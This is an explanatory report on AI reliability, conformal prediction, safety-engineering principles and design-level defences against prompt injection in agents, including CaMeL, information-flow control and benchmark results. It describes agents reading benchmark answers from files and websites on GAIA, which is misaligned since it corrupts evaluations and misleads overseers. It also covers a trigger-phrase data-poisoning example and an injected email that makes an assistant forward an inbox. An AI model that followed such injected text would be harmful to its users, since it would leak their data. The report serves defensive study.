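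The GAIA results had a different problem, which the Princeton researchers found while preparing the final version. Agents could read some answers in a file they had access to, and many had looked answers up on websites hosting the benchmark. The researchers blocked both sources before publishing the current scores. They also corrected the consistency formula, which in the preprint gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so the lower consistency figures in early coverage are out of date.

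The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on the scales. Reliability scores start high, partly because an agent that always fails can still be consistent and robust, so they have less room to rise. Between the two groups in the table, the gap to a perfect score shrank by 44% for reliability and 66% for accuracy. Reliability still improved less on this measure, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

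In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the linear trend continued. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also consider whether high enough accuracy would make the other measures unnecessary, since a perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. They estimate that agents doing high-stakes autonomous work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering separately. None of the agents in the tracker comes close to that on these benchmarks, although the newest model tested dates from May 2026.

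Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs, besides scores, a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which is valid only while those conditions hold. They add recoverability and governability to the four dimensions. They would also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and a justified decision to hand the task to a person as a success. GAIA does neither because it checks only whether the final answer matches the key.

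Rabanser and colleagues accept most of this. Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say nobody can yet apply this definition to general-purpose agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure and no fixed set of tasks or conditions. An airline that uses an agent for refunds can define all three, and it would learn more from its own tests than from an average over two benchmarks. It could also choose measures that suit the job. Consistent results are essential for refunds, but a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

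### Answer sets with a chosen error rate

Calibration scores measure how closely a model's confidence matched its accuracy on a past test. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers. The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

Suppose a model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis for an X-ray. Engineers keep 99 X-rays with known diagnoses out of training, and for each one they calculate

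score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the true diagnosis)

so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as a threshold. In general, for n held-out examples and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the 90th score is 0.8, the set for a new X-ray contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

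If the model gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis and 5% of a tumour, the prediction set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. If it gives pneumonia 97%, the set contains only pneumonia. Larger sets show the doctor which cases are uncertain.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new X-ray's score, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 others. If all 100 X-rays come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any position from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and the true diagnosis is in the set. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model gets a higher threshold and larger, less useful sets.

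This argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy it. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the IID assumption, but it fails in the same situations.

The 90% is also an average over all patients. If the sets contain the truth for 94.4% of adults but only 50% of children, and one patient in ten is a child, the overall rate is still 90%. Engineers can give each group its own guarantee by setting a separate threshold for it, if they have identified the groups and have enough held-out examples of each.

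### How a shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose 90% of the held-out X-rays are sharp and 10% are blurred. With the chosen threshold, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the sharp images and 45% of the blurred ones:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The hospital then lends the system to a clinic with an older machine, where half of the images are blurred:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%

The error rate has risen from 10% to 30%, but the software still presents its sets as 90% reliable. Only the mix of images has changed, so this is a covariate shift.

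*Weighted conformal prediction* can repair it by weighting each held-out image by the ratio of new to old probabilities, as engineers do when retraining a model for covariate shift. A sharp image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a blurred one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With 1,000 held-out images, the 900 sharp ones then have a total weight of 500, as do the 100 blurred ones. Engineers raise the threshold until the images at or below it make up 90% of the total weight. The sets might then contain the truth for 99% of sharp images and 81% of blurred ones, which averages 90% at the clinic.

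The repair makes the sets larger. Because 100 blurred images now carry half the weight, the threshold is also only about as precise as one based on 360 equally weighted images.

The method also reserves a share of the total weight for the new image, whose true score is unknown. If the new image is of a kind that made up one in 1,000 images at the hospital but half of those at the clinic, its weight is 500, about a third of the new total. That exceeds the 10% allowed for errors, so the method puts every diagnosis on its list into the set. This is a sensible response to an almost unknown kind of image, but it happens only if the weights are right. Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones, and the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

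A similar correction works for label shift, with weights based on how common each diagnosis is in the two places. Neither correction helps with a new class, because even a set containing every diagnosis on the model's list would leave out the new disease. They don't help with concept shift either, which requires new labelled examples.

When the true answers arrive steadily, engineers can adjust the error setting as they go. With a target of 10%, they might lower the setting by 0.009 after every error, which makes the next sets larger, and raise it by 0.001 after every success. These changes balance when one set in ten is wrong, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% whatever kind of shift occurs. But the method reacts only after errors have happened, so it suits forecasts of electricity demand, which engineers can check within the hour, much better than diagnoses that doctors may take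 months to confirm.

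## What does it mean to design a learning system for safety and security from the start?

Calibration and prediction sets help people judge a finished model's answers. Engineers can also act earlier, when they decide what the system will do, what data it will learn from and what its outputs can affect. They can borrow from two older fields, safety engineering and computer security.

### Four strategies from safety engineering

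Varshney takes four strategies that engineers use for machinery such as trains and boilers, and proposes a machine-learning version of each.

*Inherently safe design* means removing a hazard instead of adding a device to control it. For example, engineers could fill an airship with a gas that doesn't burn instead of using hydrogen and installing equipment to stop it igniting. In machine learning, this means using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that have no causal link to the answer. If a pneumonia model can't tell which hospital an X-ray came from, it can't use the hospital as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

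A *safety reserve* is spare capacity. If a cable can hold 10 tonnes and its designers expect a load of 2 tonnes, it has a safety factor of 5 and a safety margin of 8 tonnes. In machine learning, the uncertain load is the distribution of inputs that the system will meet. Let θ stand for one possible distribution, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under it, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model for it. Engineers choose the model with the smallest value of

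max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R*(θ) ]

which is the furthest the model could fall short of the best one. The table applies this to three invented models that sort hospital patients, treating the best of the three as the best possible.

| Model | Error if the patients stay the same | Error if many more elderly patients arrive | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 6 points |
| B | 6% | 8% | 2 points |
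| C | 10% | 6% | 6 points |

If the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the patients will stay the same, model A has the lower expected error, 4.8% compared with 6.2% for B. The safety reserve favours B, whose error is 2 points higher if the patients stay the same and 4 points lower if they change. But the engineers can include that change only if they have thought of it. The National Academies also warn that a single model chosen for robustness may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

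A system *fails safely* if it stays safe when it stops doing its job, like an electrical circuit with a fuse. A model can do this with a *reject option*, declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Engineers usually trigger this option when an input is close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney warns that closeness to the boundary is an unreliable guide where the model had few training examples, so he would send rare combinations of features to a person however confident the model is. If a system acts within milliseconds, nobody has time to examine the case, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, see no alternative to a mechanism that stops the operation, like the dead man's switch on a train.

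*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the system's core, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings. For machine learning, Varshney suggests software that warns non-specialists when they set up a model badly, for example by testing it on its training data. He also favours open-source code, which outsiders can check for hazards, but notes that code alone isn't enough because a model's behaviour also depends on its data.

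### Principles from computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for protecting stored information from people who have no right to read or change it. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise these principles, and the table applies six of them to hospital software.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
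|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each program only the powers its job requires | A model that sorts patients can't change prescriptions |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless someone has granted it | A new account can't open any records until a manager allows it |
| Complete mediation | Check permission at every access | The software checks each request for a record, not just the login |
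| Separation of privilege | Require two parties to agree | Two engineers must approve a new version of the model |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | The hospital leaves out functions it doesn't need |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret | The protection still works if an attacker knows how the software works |

According to Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), least privilege and separation of privilege became standard practice, but simplicity and complete mediation did not. Simplicity is even harder to achieve with large neural networks.

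Governments have tried to get software companies to apply such ideas before they sell a product. In April 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and agencies from several other countries published guidance in which they asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about problems and make security a priority for senior management. For example, CISA wants products to include multi-factor login at no extra cost. More than 200 manufacturers have signed its pledge to make specific, measurable improvements.

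NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, warned in June 2023 of the dangers of adding security to AI systems after they are built. Later that year, agencies from 18 countries released NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which apply the secure-by-design approach to machine learning. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation.

The current standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the 2023 guidelines and a UK code of practice. It has 13 principles and adds a final stage, the disposal of old data and models. ETSI first published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted version 2.1.1 as a European Standard that December. National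 standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

The standard is voluntary, although customers can require it in contracts. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it, so a company that meets the standard has not necessarily met the EU's AI Act.

ETSI's standard requires developers to design systems that withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, but sets no pass mark. Researchers don't yet know how to fully meet this requirement. According to the National Academies, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, an established test in which attackers make small changes to images. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier even with its controls.

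### A triage model, stage by stage

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads an arriving patient's vital signs and a nurse's notes, then recommends how soon a doctor should see the patient. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) The model's designers should first ask whether the job needs machine learning at all, as NCSC and CISA advise.

They then state the operational design domain (ODD), here adults who arrive at this hospital's emergency department and have a full set of readings. It excludes children, and disasters that bring in dozens of casualties at once. Software can check a date of birth almost perfectly, but other limits are harder. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways in good weather, and so has to recognise fog. If it uses a trained model to do that, the check will sometimes be wrong too.

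The designers next do a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how harmful each event would be. The worst event is a long wait for a patient who needs help at once. Suppose 2,000 of the department's 40,000 patients a year are urgent, the model misses 2% of them, and nurses catch three-quarters of its mistakes. Ten urgent patients a year would still wait too long. If the hospital will tolerate only two, the designers must cut the model's miss rate to 0.4% or find another safeguard. The estimate assumes that nurses won't come to trust the model and check less carefully.

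These mistakes can happen without any fault in the equipment. The National Academies explain that carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for vehicles that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities.

The designers also consider who might attack the system. A patient might exaggerate symptoms to see a doctor sooner. An outsider might infer private details about people in the training records from the model's outputs, an attack called *model inversion*. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions that the system doesn't need. If the hospital starts with a general model that accepts images and text, but triage needs only text, disabling image input removes every attack that depends on an image.

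Most machine-learning developers today would gather the hospital's past records and minimise the average error. The National Academies instead recommend dividing the ODD into scenarios, such as chest pain, stroke and falls, and requiring lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. Engineers can use a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, to estimate how much data each scenario needs.

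Suppose the model misses 8% of strokes after training on 1,000 examples and 4% after 4,000. If every fourfold increase in data halves the error, reaching 1% will take 64,000 examples. A hospital that treats 400 strokes a year would need 160 years to collect them. It could pool records with other hospitals, or accept a higher miss rate and have nurses give every patient a quick stroke test. A separate team should also collect its own test data, because developers who overlooked a kind of patient in training would probably overlook it in testing too.

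The designers then check the data and components for tampering. *Data poisoning* is an attack in which someone puts malicious data into a training set to damage a system's performance or change its behaviour. For example, an attacker might insert records of severely ill patients that contain an unusual phrase and are labelled "not urgent". The model could learn to give that label to records containing the phrase, however severe the symptoms, yet score well on ordinary tests because the phrase never appears in them.

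ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data and where it came from, and recommends that they record the web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a source was poisoned, the developers can check whether they used it.

The hospital might also download a model that someone else trained. NCSC and CISA advise isolating such models and treating them as untrusted code, because opening the file could let an attacker run programs on the hospital's computers. ETSI requires developers to publish a *cryptographic hash* of the components they share. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the hospital has the file the developer released, but not that the developer's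 training data was clean, so the hospital must rerun the evaluations itself, as ETSI requires.

Designers can add protection by limiting what the model's output can trigger. NCSC and CISA call for restricting the actions of AI components, and ETSI allows a system only the permissions it needs. The triage model needs to read waiting patients' records, but not to edit them or send anyone home. The hospital could also let the model move patients up the queue but require a nurse's approval to move them down. If the model then misjudged an urgent patient, that patient would keep the priority the nurse had given, though the wait could still grow if the model promoted too many others. Permissions matter even more for agents, which can act in many more ways.

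The hospital also has to plan for updates before the model enters service. ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new model and test its security again, and operators should be able to restore an earlier version that worked. They should also watch for gradual changes in the model's behaviour. Retraining on new records needs care because the model's own ratings affect them. If the model correctly rates a patient as urgent and quick treatment prevents complications, the record may look like that of someone who could have waited. A model retrained on such records could learn to rate similar patients as less urgent.

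### What is missing between the two fields

The National Academies' main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile. The two groups have little contact. Safety engineers traditionally write a specification and check the system against it, whereas a learned component's specification is its training data. Methods for checking ordinary software therefore don't work well on learned components, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

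An error rate of 5% on ImageNet is considered excellent, but safety standards can require critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies consider this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many wrong labels do no harm and a car's camera captures the same object in many successive images. If errors on those images were independent, the chance of getting seven in a row wrong would be below one in a billion (0.05⁷). But a network that misses a person in a wheelchair in one image will probably miss the same person in the next.

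The National Academies conclude that the rest of the system must allow for the model's mistakes. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, should slow down to get a better look. The Academies' research agenda lists ten gaps, which affect most of the stages in the triage example.

| Stage | What researchers still need to develop |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Tools for specifying and gathering the right data; public datasets divided into scenarios, with the severity of harm in each |
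| Training | Methods that cope with changes in the mix of scenarios; practical ways to prevent or detect non-causal shortcuts; explanations that take less labour to produce |
| Handling uncertainty | General ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the paths of several vehicles, and to calibrate it |
| Checking the system | Verification for large networks; tests of whole systems throughout their lives; measures suited to particular tasks |

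### Are interpretable and causal models inherently safer?

Varshney argues that people can't easily predict how a complex model will behave when a shortcut it has learned stops working. If people can read a model's rule, they can find and remove such shortcuts. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining a complex model afterwards isn't enough, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

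Suppose the triage model adds up points for low oxygen, a fast pulse and arrival by ambulance. A doctor who reads the list might question the points for the ambulance. In the city where the hospital collected its data, ambulances mostly bring very sick people, but in a rural area someone with a minor injury might call one because they have no car. A neural network could rely on the same clue without anyone noticing.

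Varshney accepts that removing the clue has a drawback. Suppose the model is right about 92% of city patients and 80% of rural ones with the ambulance information, and 89% of both without it. Removing it improves overall accuracy only if more than a quarter of future patients are rural. The hospital's own test set contains only city patients, so it would show the 3-point loss for them but not the 9-point gain for rural patients.

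Interpretability makes a hazard easier to find, whereas replacing hydrogen removes the hazard. It is therefore closer to an inspection, and the person inspecting can miss things. It also works best when a model has a few meaningful inputs. A doctor can judge a rule about pulse rates but not one about thousands of individual pixels. A transparent rule can also fail in new conditions. For example, a cholesterol threshold for heart disease is easy to read but may be wrong for a different population.

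Causal features are hard to identify. The National Academies note that methods for learning causal relationships often need controlled interventions, in which researchers change one factor and observe the effect. A hospital can't run such an experiment by lowering patients' oxygen. Even if the designers delete a misleading input, other inputs may reveal the same information. For instance, the nurse's notes might mention the paramedics.

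Designers need to know which relationships will hold in other settings, and they can't learn this from a model's structure. Checking whether a feature causes the outcome isn't quite the right test either. Fever and arrival by ambulance are both partly effects of illness and don't cause it, yet a triage model would be much worse without symptoms such as fever. Fever is linked to illness in much the same way in the city and the country, while the link between ambulance arrival and illness differs between them.

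Varshney supports his claim with argument rather than experiments, and it is only partly right. Deleting an input that people know to be misleading is inherently safe design if the remaining inputs don't reveal the same information. An interpretable model gives people a better chance of finding such inputs, which is a good reason to choose one when it loses little accuracy. NCSC and CISA are more cautious and say only that simpler, more transparent models may have benefits.

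### Can designing against known hazards help with unknown ones?

If a system can't fail in a particular way, its designers don't have to predict what might cause that failure. For example, no spark can ignite an airship filled with a gas that doesn't burn, while equipment designed to stop particular sparks protects against only those. Similarly, if a triage model has no power to send patients home, poisoned data, a new disease or a software bug can't make it do so, whereas extra training examples of strokes would mainly help it handle that one condition.

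However, the designers have to recognise the harmful outcome. They took away the model's power to send patients home because they knew it was dangerous. Limiting the model's permissions won't help if nurses slowly lose the skill of assessing patients because they rely on it. Such limits also prevent whatever good the model could have done with the extra power.

Training data can prepare a system for some surprises. The National Academies suggest that designers list the ways inputs might vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and collect or generate examples that cover this variation. A car trained this way might cope with a new vehicle that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. But the method assumes that future inputs will vary in the ways the designers listed, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

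They therefore also recommend caution towards anything the system can't identify. If a car meets an unfamiliar object that looks capable of moving, it should leave a very wide gap. This can work even if nobody foresaw the object, as long as the car detects that it is unfamiliar.

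## Can an AI agent be designed to stay safe when its model is fooled?

The triage model can't send patients home because the hospital never gave it that power. This approach is harder to apply to agents, because people use them to take actions. An email assistant with no way to send messages can't be tricked into sending one, but it also can't reply to a colleague. Its designers have to let it send email while keeping strangers from deciding what it sends and to whom.

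### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose someone asks the assistant to summarise today's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The stranger needed only the user's email address to do this. This attack is called *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly obeys text in the material it reads as an instruction.

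The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails as one sequence of text, and produces its next action from the whole sequence. A developer can mark where an email begins and ends, or tell the model to treat it as data. But the markers and warnings are also text in the sequence, and the model learned to follow them only from examples, so it may not follow them when the text is unlike those examples.

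*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as code. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison knows of no reliable way to make a language model keep instructions and untrusted text apart.

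Attackers have beaten filters that only look for suspicious text by adapting to them. Willison argues that in security even a 99% detection rate is a failing grade. If one attempt in 100 got through at random, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and real attackers choose their attempts deliberately. Malicious text may also look ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates someone with a plausible story. For example, a request for the latest sales figures could come from a manager or a fraudster posing as one.

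### Assuming that the model will be fooled

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) look for designs that stay secure even if an attacker fools the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output shouldn't cause harm later either, for example through a link that leaks private data. They think an agent built to do any task is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six patterns makes the agent less flexible.

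| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the designers didn't foresee, and any use of the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Choosing the next action in light of earlier results |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into a small question about each document |
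| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and stores its answers where the planning model can use but not read them | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Freedom to change the program after seeing the data |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Replies that take account of the user's exact wording |

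The patterns leave an attacker with different amounts of influence. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation can't add an action or change the address, but it can alter the schedule the boss receives.

The map-reduce design leaves an attacker fewer options. If a user asks the agent to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, for example, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

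Limiting the agent to a few harmless-looking tools isn't enough to keep it safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An attacker's text could still make it find a confidential file and put it on a public drive.

How much a design pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because incoming messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer check whether a query's results answer the question.

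### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels on data. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The planning model receives this request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.

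| Step in the program | What carries it out | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Get the last email | Email tool | Untrusted, because an outsider may have written it |
| Find Bob's address in the email | Reading model, which has no tools | Untrusted, because it comes from the email |
| Send the reminder to that address | Email tool, after a policy check | None needed |

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox. The reading model may be fooled, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. The planning model never reads the email, so the email can't fool it.

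The reading model could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. With the dual LLM pattern alone, the attacker would then receive the reminder, and in another request might receive a confidential document. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks a policy before sending anything. In this example, the policy allows email only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

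CaMeL's check is more precise than least privilege alone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent has permission to send email, an injected instruction can make it send private data. CaMeL checks each message, including where its contents came from.

Splitting the work can also improve privacy. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the emails. The company that runs the planning model would then see the user's request but none of them.

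### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents tasks such as handling email and bank payments, and injects instructions into the data they read. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a reduction of about one-twelfth.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a much lower task success rate for CaMeL. On the whole benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, though it didn't stop every attack.

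Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models. CaMeL succeeded in 37.5% of runs with either model when its policy checks were on, and in 67% with one model and 71% with the other when they were off. Because there are so few tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, but the success rate was much lower with the checks on for both models.

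Differences in setup may explain part of the gap between these results and the original ones. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs to know the output's format. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out the format, and CaMeL needs it to achieve reasonable results. Developers have to add it only once for each set of tools, which is a modest amount of work.

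With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 runs that Garby and colleagues completed. In about two-thirds of their combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call that the program for that task would never contain. Committing to the program before reading any data was usually enough to stop these attacks. The labels matter most when the program already includes the dangerous action. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, an attacker only has to change the recipient.

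CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The increase depends heavily on the design. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's total token use. A version of FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data, added 29.6 times that total because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

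### Controlling the flow of information

CaMeL's labels are a form of *information-flow control*, which computer scientists began developing in the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. Each piece of data gets an *integrity* label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, such as public or a list of people who may read it. Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Injected instructions can't override this software's decision, because it checks labels and doesn't interpret the text as instructions.

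Microsoft gives an example without an attacker. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which Marco isn't allowed to see yet. Marco has also emailed Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Once the agent has read both messages, the people allowed to read its reply are those allowed to read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval. This prevents a leak, but it would also block a reply that didn't mention the sales figures, because the label depends on what the agent has read and not on what it writes.

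A system that tracks only the steps a program takes can get labels wrong. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich", then changes it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so a system that updates labels only when a value changes would leave the variable labelled public, even though the value "rich" now reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter.

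To rule out such leaks, they developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a *noninterference* theorem about it. Imagine two runs of a program with the same public inputs but different secrets, A and B. Ideally, someone who sees only the public results would learn nothing about which secrets went in. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the definition compares probabilities. For every public result r, it requires

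P(r | A) = P(r | B)

The theorem guarantees this for programs that always finish. But some runs stop early, for instance because a policy check blocks an action, and whether a run stops can depend on a secret. The guarantee then becomes

D ≤ (s_A + s_B) / 2

where s_A and s_B are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish. D measures how far apart their public results are: it is half the sum of the differences between P(r | A) and P(r | B) over all results r. If 4% of runs with secret A and 2% with secret B fail to finish, D can't exceed 3%.

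The theorem also applies to integrity. Untrusted text can't influence any value that keeps the label "trusted", apart from the same exception for runs that stop. This holds for every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running, so it doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack. Garby and colleagues proved the theorem about the same interpreter that runs the agent, and checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

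The guarantee depends on correct labels and checks. If a developer labels a malicious web page as trusted, or forgets to put a check on the payment tool, the agent can send money to an attacker without violating the theorem. The limit on leaks applies to each run separately, so someone who can restart an agent repeatedly and see whether it stops may learn more each time. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL had this weakness because it retried failed programs outside the part of the system that tracked labels.

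Many useful tasks also need an exception. An agent that pays a bill has to pass an account number from an untrusted document to the payment tool. In LLMbda, the program can *endorse* the number, which means relabelling it as trusted. The theorem still protects secrets, but it no longer guarantees that the document can't influence the payment. The risk is smaller if the endorsed item has only a few possible values. For example, if an agent sorts email into one of eight categories and endorses the category, an attacker can choose the category but can't insert text of their own.

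Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the same banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the ordinary runs, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. With Qwen3.7-plus, success fell from 75% to 62.5% when the researchers removed the agent's ability to make endorsements. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. The agent was doing what the user had asked, so blocking the attack would also have meant blocking genuine bills.

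### Writing the policies and allowing exceptions

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, and mistakes are easy to make. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a tool whose output has no label counts as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads web pages, the framework will treat text from any page as trusted, including text written by an attacker. This is the reverse of a fail-safe default, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted.

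A single label for everything the agent has read may also be too crude. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) considers a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two documents and report them in a particular online project. The documents should supply the tables' contents, but only the user should choose the project. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that enforces such a rule for each part of an action and also catches accidents, such as an agent mistaking a table heading for the project's name.

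Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and the checker wrongly accepted none of them. When they changed it to treat every source as equally trusted, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. These were recorded events, however, and the researchers haven't yet tested the checker against attackers who try to defeat the labelling itself.

An agent with a strict policy will keep asking for permission. Willison warns that people who get too many requests start approving everything, and he is uneasy about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Microsoft's approach is to ask only when an action breaks a policy and to show where the untrusted data came from. Even then, a user who expects the agent to send a message may not notice that the message's contents have changed.

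Developers can also build exceptions into the software, but its guarantee may then no longer cover the working system. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that one version of its defence cuts off the dangerous paths it tracks between untrusted data and an action. All the experiments use a looser version, which can restore an action that the path check blocked if a separate check finds that the user authorised it. This version completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent and usually allowed the fewest successful attacks. But the full proof doesn't apply to it, and its results don't measure how useful the stricter version would be.

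Developers also need to check that isolation works in practice. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta attributed real-world intrusions by models under test to misconfigured test environments.

### What developers have released

The most complete versions of these designs are still experimental. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework in May 2026 as a feature that developers must switch on. When switched on, it hides untrusted text from the main model by default and sends that text to a second model that has no tools. If developers turn off this hiding, policy checks still apply. For example, a public bug report might cause the main model to read a private file, but a policy can stop the agent from posting the contents publicly.

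Microsoft also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. It doesn't yet cover every tool. GitHub's server for connecting agents to code can also label its results if a developer enables the option. These releases show that the approach can fit into existing products, but not how many people use it. Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that most agents in use relied on warnings in the prompt or hand-made lists of permitted actions.

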